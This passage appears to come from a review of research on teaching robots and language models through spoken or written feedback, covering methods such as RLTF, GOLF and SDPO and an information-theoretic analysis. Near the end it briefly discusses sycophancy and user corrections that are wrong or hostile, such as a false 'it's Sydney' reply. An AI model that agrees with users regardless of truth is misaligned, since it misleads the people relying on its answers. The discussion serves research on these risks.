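"But go for the squares" contains no positive or negative words, so its sentiment is 0. The literal learner, the simplest of the three that Sumers and colleagues built, takes this to mean that squares are worth nothing on average. With the paper's settings, pink squares fall to about +9, and blue and yellow squares to about −4. Pink circles and triangles rise to about +14, because pink objects still have to average out as good. The agent will therefore choose pink circles and triangles first, even though the teacher asked for squares.

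The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. It gives a neutral remark a sentiment of +15, because people seldom mention something for no reason. After every remark, it also makes an update with a sentiment of −30 for all the features the person left out. Pink squares, which the teacher has mentioned twice, rank highest, and objects that are neither pink nor square rank lowest. This is probably close to what the teacher meant, although splitting the message at the comma lost the contrast expressed by "but".

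Both learners also need the classifier to recognise the second half as a description. If it labelled "go for" as an action, the program would search the phrase for a corner of the board and find none.

The third learner is a small neural network, trained on the human pairs' games, that predicts the values directly from the message and the objects collected. It averages the words of a message, which discards their order, so it could hardly distinguish this message from one with "pink" and "squares" swapped. It also mishandled negative descriptions such as "yellow is bad", which were rare in its training data.

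Sumers and colleagues recruited 104 pairs of people for the original game, then 148 new teachers who each taught one of the three programs. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Replayed messages from the human pairs | Live human teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

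The pragmatic learner nearly matched people, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. Two crude assumptions about conversation added about eight points compared with taking the words literally. The values it inferred also applied to new boards, unlike an instruction such as "top left".

Learning from language was much easier in the game than it would be in a kitchen, because the game had nine kinds of object with easily named features and the researchers wrote the list of synonyms by hand. The penalty for unmentioned features works when a teacher can describe everything valuable in a few words. A household robot with the same rule would avoid most of the house, because people don't praise ordinary places like the hallway. Praise is also ambiguous. If the agent collects four good objects and one bad one, "good job" raises its estimate for all five. This ambiguity matters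 because 63% of rounds contained such a judgement, while 34% contained a description and 6% named an action. Teachers tended to describe at first and move to praise as the learner improved.

### "Slower than that"

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, replace the synonym lists with a learned map. Two networks convert robot movements and phrases into points and arrows in the same space. The training examples are pairs of movements, A and B, with a phrase describing how B differs from A. Writing φ for a movement's position and ψ for a phrase's arrow, the networks minimise

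loss = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

where σ turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the arrow for "move slower" points from the faster movement to the slower one. It doesn't matter at this stage whether anybody wants the robot to slow down.

When the owner watches a movement at φ and says "slower than that", the algorithm uses φ + ψ to represent a hypothetical improved movement. It trains a reward model to score that movement above the one she saw, using the same comparison formula that DeepMind's team applied to marked moments.

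Yang and colleagues also infer from this remark that slowing down is probably the most valuable change, because the owner could have said "higher" or "farther from the stove" but chose speed. The algorithm therefore trains the reward model to prefer the slower imagined movement to the ones that other phrases would have produced.

Their simulated trainers were most likely to comment on whichever feature offered the largest gain, so in simulation this second assumption was nearly true by design. A real owner may instead comment on whatever is easiest to put into words. She may say "slower" because that is easier than describing the angle of the cup, even if the angle bothers her more.

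Keeping a record of the remarks proved important. In one version, the robot discarded each remark after using it to pick a better movement. Its movements improved, but it could get stuck switching between a few that were good but not the best. The reward model is trained on every remark so far, which should prevent this.

Ten people taught a real robot arm to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan on a stove. Each typed 20 remarks on single movements and, separately, made 20 choices between pairs of movements. On questionnaires, they scored language 23.9% higher on average. A remark also took 11.3% less time than a choice, despite the typing, probably because they had only one movement to watch. However, eight people found choosing between pairs convenient, compared with six for language. Their ratings of the robot's best movement also fell between the fifth and tenth remarks.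 Yang and colleagues can't fully explain this drop, and with only ten people it may be due to chance. A clearer limitation is that the map covers only the objects in its training data. If those movements never involved a kettle, the map has no reliable direction for "farther from the kettle".

### Letting a language model sort it out

People often mix several kinds of feedback in a single remark. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo, 2024) describes ECLAIR, which uses a language model to separate them. In one example, a robot moves left and the trainer says, "That's wrong! You should have gone right. Now try to go up!" A speech recogniser transcribes this, and the language model receives the text with the robot's last action, a description of the task and the list of possible actions. It returns an evaluation (−1), a correction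 ("right") and guidance for the next step ("up").

Each part changes the robot differently. The evaluation changes the value of going left by the same rule that TAMER uses for a press. The correction changes the value of going right as if the trainer had praised it, with α as the learning rate:

Q(s, right) ← Q(s, right) + α(1 − Q(s, right))

If both values start at 0 and α is 0.3, the value of left falls to −0.3 and the value of right rises to 0.3. The robot then goes up because guidance overrides its policy for one step. A "wrong" button would only have lowered the value of left.

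The robot stores the correction in its action values, but it retains nothing from the guidance unless the trainer approves of the result. Trainers often did approve. Tarakli and colleagues found that people mostly used evaluation and guidance, and suggest that they guided the robot to a good move and then praised it, which left little to correct.

In one study, 12 people taught a palm-sized robot to pick up a cube and put it down in the right place on a grid of 25 cells. Each person taught it once by speaking and once with TAMER's "correct" and "wrong" buttons, for eight episodes each time. The published learning curves cover ten of them. The robot performed close to expert level from the first few episodes when taught by speech, but began to succeed only towards the end when taught with buttons. People gave more feedback by speech than by button in the first two episodes, but less from the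 third onward, and their spoken feedback fell almost to nothing.

ECLAIR passes the language model only the robot's last action, so the model can't identify when "that's wrong" refers to the whole route. Tarakli and colleagues checked the model's interpretations on 20 remarks and found that rewording the prompt or translating the remarks into four other languages made little difference. The test was easy, though, because it used so few remarks and the robot had only six possible actions.

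### Talking to a robot with two policies

Robots that handle soft or slippery objects need far more than six actions. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) split the job between two policies. The high-level policy turns camera images into a short instruction, such as "pick up the bag". The low-level policy converts the instruction and the images into joint movements for two arms. Because the instructions are already in English, a person can interrupt the high-level policy and instruct the low-level policy directly. After she says "stop" (or "pardon"), the robot follows her spoken correction, such as "move a bit to the left".

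The system saves the trainer's correction with the images from the moment of the interruption and the two seconds before it. Shi and colleagues later use these examples, without any reward, to retrain the high-level policy to imitate the trainer's words, so that it gives the same instruction in a similar situation. The low-level policy doesn't change.

The robot packed three objects into a small plastic bag, prepared trail mix and cleaned sticky sweets off a plate. Operators with no background in computer science or robotics gave the corrections. With spoken corrections, success rates at the different stages of bag packing rose by 25 to 50 percentage points. After retraining, the rates were still 20 to 45 points above the starting level without any corrections. The retrained policy had begun to correct itself, for instance by sending the low-level policy an instruction to open the gripper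 wider before trying again. The operators had also recorded the demonstrations used to train the low-level policy, so they probably knew better than a new owner would which phrases worked.

A correction can help only if the low-level policy can carry it out. Even when a person chose the instructions, the robot was far from perfect and did only a little better than the retrained policy, so Shi and colleagues concluded that further progress had to come from the low-level policy. Grounding was also a problem for general-purpose models at the time. When GPT-4V was used as the high-level policy, it generated an instruction to lower a gripper that was already touching the table.

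A year later, *Hi Robot* (2025) put a vision-language model trained partly on synthetic prompts in the high-level role. It followed instructions over 40% more accurately than GPT-4o on average, and it could handle remarks that don't name an action. If a user says "that's not trash" while the robot is clearing a table, the robot has to infer that the user means the bowl it just picked up and wants it put back down. But the robot can follow such a remark without learning from it. Unless the system also saves the remark or retrains on it, the robot may pick up the bowl again the next time it clears the table.

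### Making a correction last, and checking it first

Retraining can preserve a correction, but it is slow. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes ARCHITECT, in which a language model writes the robot's policy as program code. After a failure or at the end of an episode, the system asks a person what to change. It condenses the answer into a short rule or piece of code and adds it to a library, and the language model receives the whole library whenever it writes new code. The owner who says "not so full next time" shouldn't have to repeat it next week. A rule that misstates what she meant will also persist, but she could read it, unlike a network's weights.

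*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) stores corrections in the reward function instead. Its language model can add a feature the robot lacks, broaden an overly specific one or remove an irrelevant one. For the tea robot, "watch out for wet floors" could add wetness, "not just the blue rug, any rug" could broaden a feature, and "the colour of the cup doesn't matter" could remove one. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each remaining feature matters. The tests included a real robot and corrections people had phrased in their own words.

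Some remarks, such as "stay away", are unclear without context. *Masked IRL* (2025) resolves the ambiguity by giving a language model two paths, the one a person demonstrated and the shortest one between the same points. If the demonstrated path bends around the table, the model can infer that the person meant "stay away from the table". *QuickLAP* (2025) combines words with a push on the robot's arm. In a controlled test with six utterances, its error in estimating what the person valued was 0.044, compared with 0.102 for pushes alone. Using only the words in the update did about as well (0.043), but even in that case the language model had received a description of the push.

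All of these systems assume that the person is right. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) points out that people misremember where things are or refer to the wrong container, and that a robot which accepts every correction may replace one mistake with another. If the owner says "the cup is in the left cupboard" but she moved it yesterday, the robot could look in the cupboard before changing its plan. The paper studies this kind of checking in text-only household tasks with simulated users, whose corrections the researchers could make right or wrong. A robot can't check a correction like "slower than that" in the same way, because the only evidence about how fast the owner wants her tea is what she says and does.

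## How does a language model learn from written feedback?

Unlike most of the robots in the last section, a language model can take feedback in words directly. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies "YES, water is wet." If the user complains, "I said YES or NO only", the model will probably reply with just "YES".

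The correction lasts only as long as the conversation. The complaint becomes part of the model's input but doesn't change its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. So the next person who asks for YES or NO may get the full sentence again.

Training a model to use feedback doesn't necessarily improve the answers it gives without feedback. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for both its first answer to a puzzle and a second answer written after a critique. The second answers improved, but on puzzles about who is lying, the model got 35% of first answers right, compared with 37% for a model trained without critiques. The model had learned to use a critique, but it won't have one when a new user asks a question.

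A language model is a policy in the sense used so far. The state is the text already written, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An answer of 300 tokens is a chain of 300 actions, and the feedback usually comes after the last one. For the feedback to have a lasting effect, an algorithm has to change the probabilities the model gives those tokens when the prompt contains the question but not the feedback.

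### Training on the corrected answer

The simplest way is to have the model revise its answer with the critique in view, and then train it to give the revised answer without the critique. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues did this in 2022 and 2023 with critiques written by people. They used supervised learning, which raises the probability of every token in a good revision. Song and colleagues write the update as

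change in θ ∝ R(revision) × ∇ log π(revision | question)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and R is 1 for a good revision and 0 for a bad one. The zero means that the model learns nothing from bad revisions. A good revision also gets the same weight whether the model already answers the question well or has never got it right.

RLTF-SD, the first of Song and colleagues' two methods, replaces R with an advantage:

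A = R(revision) − average R of the first attempts

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times, gets it right twice, and gets every revision right. The first attempts have an average score of 0.25, so each revision has an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more likely as a first answer. A wrong revision would have an advantage of −0.25 and become less likely. Once all the first attempts are correct, a correct revision has an advantage of 0, so the model no longer learns from it.

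The usual method compares each revision's reward with the average reward of the revisions. In this example that average is 1, so every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing, even though the critiques had worked perfectly. If critiques raise the success rate to 95%, all the revisions will be correct in about two thirds of groups of eight, and the model will learn nothing from those groups. Comparing revisions with first attempts avoids this problem.

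The model wrote the revisions after seeing a critique, but the update treats them as if it had written them without one. The standard correction is to multiply each update by the ratio of the revision's probability without the critique to its probability with it, but this ratio can become extreme over a long answer. On competition mathematics, the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differed by an average of 142, a factor of about 10⁶². Song and colleagues left the ratio out. This biases the updates, but in their tests it gave steadier training and better results than two methods that keep the ratio within limits. It also did better than supervised learning on the correct revisions.

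### Training on the critique

Song and colleagues' second method, RLTF-FM, trains the model to write the critique itself. Given a question and the model's own answer, the algorithm minimises

loss = −log π(critique | question, answer)

alongside the ordinary training on rewards. Researchers had tried predicting feedback in dialogue systems as early as 2016.

Song and colleagues suggest that learning to criticise improves a model's first answers because critiques give it something to learn from even when it rarely succeeds. Before training, their model solved about one in 1,000 problems in one of the puzzle tasks, so it would have learned almost nothing from a reward for success. Every failed attempt can still get a critique, and to predict that critique the network has to represent what was wrong with the answer. The same network writes the answers, so the improved representation may make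 those better too.

A proof for a simplified model that learns from a fixed set of answers shows that predicting critiques changes parts of the model's internal representation that a rare reward hardly affects. The proof doesn't establish that the answers get better, so the evidence for that comes from experiments.

A model trained this way can also criticise its own answer and try again without outside feedback. In Song and colleagues' tests, the gains from this levelled off after a handful of rounds. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, also trained a model to predict a teacher's critiques. It later did better when it criticised itself than when it got hints from a teacher model that had the correct answer. They found this surprising and hypothesised that the teacher's critiques had kept the model from getting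 stuck in a loop.

### How much the critiques helped

In Song and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote all the feedback in place of a human trainer. The trainer was a Qwen3 model with about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The trainer's critiques were up to 200 words long and ended with a verdict on whether the answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of the learner's first answers that were correct, with no critique available.

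| Task | Before training | Reward alone | Reward, with critique and second attempt | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path (through a grid) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix (distances in a grid) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
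| AIME24 (harder competition mathematics) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The gains on the first two puzzles are very large. On Binary Matrix, ordinary reward training on critiqued conversations produced nearly all of the improvement in first answers, which is an exception to the claim that such training does little for them.

The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On MATH500 they were 2 to 8 percentage points over reward alone, depending on the method and the training problems. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, they amounted to less than one extra problem solved. One likely reason is that a program generated the training and test puzzles in the same way, so a lesson from one puzzle applies directly to the next, whereas competition problems have less in common.

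Some of the sample critiques also give away the answer. In a Shortest Path example, the critique lists every square on the way to the destination. In a mathematics example, it corrects the model's last addition and states the total, which is the answer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a large model passing its solutions to a small one. Song and colleagues could have separated this effect from the benefit of critiques by training the small model directly on the large one's solutions, but they didn't make that comparison.

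In the Knights and Knaves sample, by contrast, the critique is that the model assumed one character was honest without checking. It includes a suggestion to test assumptions for contradictions, but doesn't identify the liars. The revision discusses truth tables for several steps, then gives the right answer without deriving it. A reward based only on the final answer will reinforce the whole text, including reasoning that didn't contribute to the answer.

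Song and colleagues also tested whether the content of the critiques mattered. They replaced each critique with a single sentence saying that the previous answer was correct or incorrect, and trained again on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics. RLTF-SD did clearly worse on both. This fits how the method works, since it depends on revisions that are better than the first attempts, and the word "incorrect" gives the model little to revise with. With ordinary reward training on Knights and Knaves, neither kind of feedback had much effect on first answers. The test is good evidence that RLTF-SD uses the content of the critiques, but it doesn't show how much of their value came from the explanation and how much from the solution.

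### When every attempt fails

Revisions are most useful on questions the model can't answer at all. GRPO, the reward-only method in these comparisons, samples eight answers to each question and reinforces those that score above their average. If all eight fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes GOLF, a method that puts the failed answers and their critiques into one prompt and asks the model for eight revisions. If all the original answers failed but a revision succeeds, the revision replaces one of the failures. The group's average reward is then 1/8, so the successful revision has an advantage of 0.875 and each remaining failure has an advantage of −0.125. The model also practises revising, which should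 give it better revisions to learn from later.

Huang and colleagues used GOLF to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 requests from real users, with a large model as both critic and judge. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges answers to everyday requests, GOLF needed 80 training steps to match the final score of a version that learned from the judge's verdicts alone. Across three tests, GOLF was about 2.2 times as sample-efficient, measured in training steps.

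Most of that advantage disappears when measured by the number of answers generated. GOLF generates eight first answers and eight revisions for each prompt, so the baseline needed only about 1.1 times as many answers to reach the same level. GOLF still ended with better scores than a baseline that generated 16 first answers per prompt, so the additional answers don't account for its whole lead.

The way the model learned from revisions greatly affected its scores. GOLF averaged 49.6 points over five tests. The average was 36.1 when Huang and colleagues instead used supervised learning on the same kind of revisions, and 36.0 when they inserted a revision every time, even if the model had already succeeded without help. The last result is a strong argument for using revisions only on questions the model can't answer without help.

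GOLF also improved results in mathematics, where Qwen3-8B scored 58.5% on AIME24, compared with 55.1% with reward alone. The feedback there consisted of a statement that the answer was wrong, followed by the correct answer, so it is hard to count as criticism.

### Finding the words the user objected to

RLTF-SD and GOLF need a second answer and a way to score it, and an ordinary conversation may include neither. SDPO, the method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, needs only the conversation so far (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o).

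It calculates the probability of each token in the answer twice. The first time, the model sees the conversation as it was when it answered. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's later message and a note telling the model to use it as guidance. With this extra text in view, the model is called the hindsight model, although its parameters are the same. The advantage of token i is the difference between the two log probabilities:

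Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here is how that might work for "YES, water is wet", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint in view | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| , | 0.80 | 0.08 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

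Most of the blame falls on the comma, where the model carried on instead of stopping. The last two words get none because, after "YES, water", they are the natural way to continue even for a model that has seen the complaint. The algorithm then updates the parameters:

θ ← θ + α Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

This is the COACH update with Aᵢ in place of the trainer's press, because ∇ log π equals ∇π / π. A single "bad" for the whole answer would have made "YES" less likely along with the comma. In SDPO, the model assigns credit itself by inferring what the complaint refers to. OpenClaw-RL, which learns while people use it, also trains a model on the predictions it makes after seeing a user's reply.

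The paper argues theoretically that SDPO increases the user's satisfaction, which it treats as a hidden reward. It assumes that users tend to send messages that go with a high reward, and that the hindsight model follows Bayes' rule, favouring answers that would have made the user's message more likely. The paper calls these assumptions idealised, and they fit complaints badly. A user is much more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a full sentence than after a bare "YES". Given the question and the complaint, a strictly Bayesian model would therefore infer that the answer had been a full sentence, and would make the comma more likely. SDPO gets the example right because the model treats the complaint as an instruction about how to answer, as the added note specifies.

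### Fourteen thousand real conversations

The main experiment used 14,000 conversations with real people from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. These provided about 50,000 user replies for training. Older OpenAI models had written the answers, so the models in training learned from complaints about other models' mistakes.

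| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (everyday requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

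The larger Qwen model improved on all five tests. The smaller one gained 8.2 points on everyday requests but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding, the only clear decline in this experiment. Two versions of a third model, Olmo3-7B, gained at most 1.8 points on any test. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because many of the changes are small and other language models judged the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard answers.

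Supervised training on the answers in the conversations cut the smaller Qwen model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, which means the gains didn't come from copying them. Users were dissatisfied at some point in more than half of the conversations, so many of the answers were poor examples to follow.

Choosing conversations that contained feedback also mattered. WildFeedback keeps about 3% of WildChat. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations picked at random instead, its gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its score on mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

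In the published examples, a user message unrelated to the model's answer usually teaches the model almost nothing, as it should. When the user follows a drafted email with "What is 27*4?", every token in the draft gets an advantage close to zero. Occasionally a change of subject produces a slightly positive advantage, as if moving on were mild approval. Similarly, Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man agent learned better when it counted silence as "good".

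The same method can adapt a model to one user, although the researchers tested this only with simulated users. One language model both played the user and judged the answers, which probably made the task easier than pleasing a person. When the simulated user liked short, casual answers for beginners, the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's over 85% of the time after 50 replies. After 250 replies, the simulated user switched to the opposite taste, and the trained model soon adapted.

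### The wording of a critique

SDPO can learn from any text that changes the model's predictions, but some texts change them in the wrong places. Kara and Ersoy (2026) tested this in mathematics in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. Self-distillation is the general name for training a model to match the predictions it makes when given additional text. Kara and Ersoy trained a small Qwen model with three kinds of feedback: a reward for a correct final answer, a complete reference solution, and a critique that followed the model's own solution step by step. A larger model wrote the critiques using the reference solution, so the second and third conditions drew on much the same knowledge.

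The model trained on step-by-step critiques solved 35.8% of test problems on average, compared with 30.6% for reference solutions and 19.7% for reward alone. The test had only 30 problems, so the gap between the first two is about one and a half problems. Kara and Ersoy also reported each method's best score during training, but they chose it using the same test problems, which inflates the score for all three methods.

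With a reference solution, the token-by-token advantages were negative almost everywhere, even in fully correct solutions. The reference may use different notation or a different route, so after seeing it the model assigns a lower probability to its own wording. With the step-by-step critique, the advantages were positive on correct steps and dropped sharply at the mistake.

This worked only if the critic followed strict rules. It had to copy the correct steps word for word, leave out the wrong step and write a corrected one in its place. Two more natural ways of writing a critique failed:

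- If the critic wrote only that a step was correct, without repeating it, the correct tokens received negative advantages.
- If the critic quoted the wrong step in full and then explained the error, the wrong tokens received positive ones.

Kara and Ersoy suggest that both failures occur because language models tend to continue text by copying earlier parts of it. Having the mistake in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat it, whatever the critic adds afterwards.

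People don't write feedback like this. A user might say "the first half is fine", which is bare approval, or paste back a faulty line with "this is wrong", which quotes the error. The examples from SDPO on conversations show sensible advantages after ordinary remarks, so the problem may be worst in long mathematical solutions. Neither paper measures how often users' wording would make the model learn the opposite of what they meant.

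### Can the model use the feedback, and is it right?

Each of these methods works only if the model can already use the feedback. If a critique doesn't change what the model would write, the revisions are no better than the first attempts, SDPO's advantages are close to zero, and the model has little to learn from.

Klissarov and colleagues tested three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5, all from 2025, on hard problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A teacher model with access to the solution gave hints without revealing the answer. The larger models made better use of the hints, but all of them left many problems unsolved after several rounds. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash got detailed hints about a differential equation but twice repeated its original wrong answer, the second time without further reasoning. Today's models are stronger, so the exact limits will have moved, but models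 are still least likely to be able to use a critique on the hardest problems, where they need it most.

A model can be trained to make better use of feedback during a conversation. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems alone, rewarding it for reaching the right answer at any point in a conversation with the teacher. With hints, it then nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult mathematics test. Its average score on three other kinds of problem rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, while ordinary training on single answers made no difference. The researchers say that turning what a model learns during a conversation into lasting knowledge remains to be done. A model trained this way might make a better hindsight model for SDPO, but they didn't try that.

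The results from real conversations show no simple rule for which models benefit. The smaller Qwen model made both the largest single gain and the clearest loss, although the SDPO researchers suggest that the method works best when the original model can reliably interpret users' replies, and that the signal is weaker in smaller models.

The feedback also has to be right. RLTF-SD and GOLF have some protection because they score every revision. If a bad critique leads to a wrong answer, RLTF-SD makes that answer less likely and GOLF doesn't insert it. RLTF-FM still rewards correct answers, but it also trains the model to reproduce the critique, even if the critique is wrong. A user's reply may be wrong, whereas self-distillation typically relies on information known to be correct, such as a reference solution (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Natural Language Actor-Critic*).

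Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." With this reply in its prompt, the hindsight model might lower the probability of "Canberra" from 0.95 to 0.38. The advantage of "Canberra" is then −0.92, and SDPO makes the correct answer less likely for the next user. If the probability falls only to 0.93, the advantage is −0.02 and the update does little harm. Unlike Advise, SDPO has no setting for the trainer's consistency (C), so the effect of a correction depends on how much it changes the hindsight model's probabilities. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant replies from hostile ones, and suggests adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets them.

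Training a model to be more responsive to feedback could also make it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users whether or not they are right. Klissarov and colleagues raise this question but leave it to further study. In their experiments, the teacher had the correct solution, so the model nearly always benefited from following its hints.

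## How much more can a sentence tell than a yes or a no?

Song and colleagues' model learned less from a bare "correct" or "incorrect" than from a full critique, partly because feedback with only two options can't carry more than one bit of information. One bit is what an agent gains from the answer to a yes-or-no question when it considers both answers equally likely. A press of "good" or "bad" usually carries less.

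### What a press is worth

An agent learns little from a press it could have predicted. If p is the probability that the owner presses "good", and she never makes a mistake, the average information in each press is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.9 and 0.08 at p = 0.99, so the robot learns less from each press as it improves. A learner that nearly always fails also gets little information from each verdict. Song and colleagues' model started with one success in 1,000 on one of the puzzles, and at that rate a verdict of right or wrong carries about 0.01 bits.

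Mistakes reduce the figure further. If the trainer has consistency C and her mistakes are random, a label's capacity, the most it can carry on average, is 1 − H(C) bits.

| Consistency, C | Capacity of one label, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.55 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

The steep fall in information as C approaches 0.5 matches the steep rise in the number of labels that Advise needs there. A press carries even less information when it is both predictable and noisy. If the robot is already 90% sure its route is right, a press from an owner with C = 0.8 carries about 0.1 bits.

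### Why length is a poor measure

Suppose the robot considers its three routes equally likely to be the one its owner wants. It lacks log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and she can supply all of them with two words, "short detour". "Well, that was certainly one way of getting here" is much longer, but it may leave the three routes as likely as before. A computer needs several hundred bits to store that remark, but those bits only specify the letters. What matters for learning is how far the remark reduces the agent's uncertainty:

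information about the goal = uncertainty before the remark − average uncertainty after it

The information an agent gains from a sentence depends on what it already assumes and can't exceed its initial uncertainty. Suppose a robot works in 20 rooms and, for each room independently, thinks its owner is as likely as not to mind it crossing a wet floor there. "Keep off wet floors" then supplies 20 bits, as much as 20 error-free button presses, one for each room. If the robot already assumes that she feels the same about every room, the sentence supplies one bit, as would a single press.

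Counting bits doesn't show how much an agent will improve. The blog post *bits per sample* points out that a language model learning from rewards may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets one reward, while ordinary pretraining gives it something to learn from at every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that on long tasks a pass-or-fail result gives a model less than one bit per million tokens it generates, based on a guess at how long such attempts are. Yet models have kept improving through this kind of training, so *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) questions the inefficiency argument.

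Part of the explanation may be that a small amount of information can make a large difference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that choosing the best of eight finished training runs conveys at most three bits about the right answers, but even one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. By the same logic, a button press helps an agent most when it already has a good option to choose.

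### Ruling out hypotheses

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of learning from language feedback alone. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives feedback in words. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. The agent's regret is the total reward it has missed by not taking the best action every time.

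The agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward and feedback for every action. For a film recommender, a hypothesis might be that the user enjoys fantasy films made this century. The agent must be able to work out how good each action would be under a given hypothesis. It also has a verifier, which compares a hypothesis with the feedback on an action and returns a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means the two are consistent.

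A loss of 0 means only that this feedback hasn't contradicted the hypothesis. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an agent bets on a coin whose probability of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If it bets on heads and hears "match", the verifier rules out 0, because that coin never lands heads. No run of matches and misses will distinguish the other two values, since this verifier rejects a value only if it makes the feedback impossible. A remark that the coin seems to favour tails could rule out 0.5 as well.

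The transfer eluder dimension measures how hard such a problem is. Suppose the agent has tried some actions and heard the feedback on each. A new action, a, is still open if two hypotheses, η and η′, both fit that feedback closely but disagree about the new action's reward by more than a small amount ε:

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| > ε

The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which feedback on the earlier actions never determines the value of the next one. A low number means that feedback on a few actions determines the value of all the others. Russo and Van Roy's original eluder dimension, from 2013, measures how well past rewards determine future ones, whereas Xu and colleagues' version measures how well past feedback determines rewards that the agent can't see.

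They prove that, by this measure, learning from feedback is no harder than learning from reward if the verifier can use the feedback to distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. Random text has an infinite dimension because it never rules out any hypotheses.

### A lock with five dials

Xu and colleagues' main example is a hidden solution with L reasoning steps and S options for each. It works like a combination lock, for example one with five dials of ten digits each, which has 100,000 combinations. The table gives the transfer eluder dimension, ignoring constants. The last column shows the average information in the first reply if every combination is equally likely.

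| What the agent learns from a guess | Dimension | With S = 10, L = 5 | Bits in the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole combination is right | S^L | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Which dial is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 | 0.5 |
| The correct digit for the first wrong dial | L | 5 | 3.7 |
| The whole combination | 1 | 1 | 16.6 |

If the agent learns only whether the lock opened, each failure eliminates one combination, and the agent may have to try nearly all of them. If it is told which dial is the first wrong one, it can solve the dials in order, trying at most ten digits on each. A correction also gives it the right digit for that dial, so the number of digits no longer matters. With 1,000 options on each of the five dials, the agent could need up to 5,000 tries if told only where the first mistake is, but it would still need at most five corrections.

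The reply that locates the first mistake carries only half a bit on average, less than a single yes or no can carry. A verdict on the whole combination tells the agent far less because it is nearly always "no". The saving from 100,000 guesses to 50 therefore comes from judging the steps separately, which a trainer can do with buttons. If she presses "good" or "bad" for each dial after every guess, the agent finds the combination within ten guesses and 50 presses. Xu and colleagues give a similar case, a hidden string of L binary digits, where learning whether each digit is right reduces the dimension from 2^L to 1. Their feedback is in words, but a row of lights could convey the same information.

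The trainers who taught agents with TAMER and COACH pressed buttons during the task rather than once at the end, so the fairer comparison in the lock example is between 50 for button presses and 5 for corrections. Corrections still have a large advantage, which grows with the number of options.

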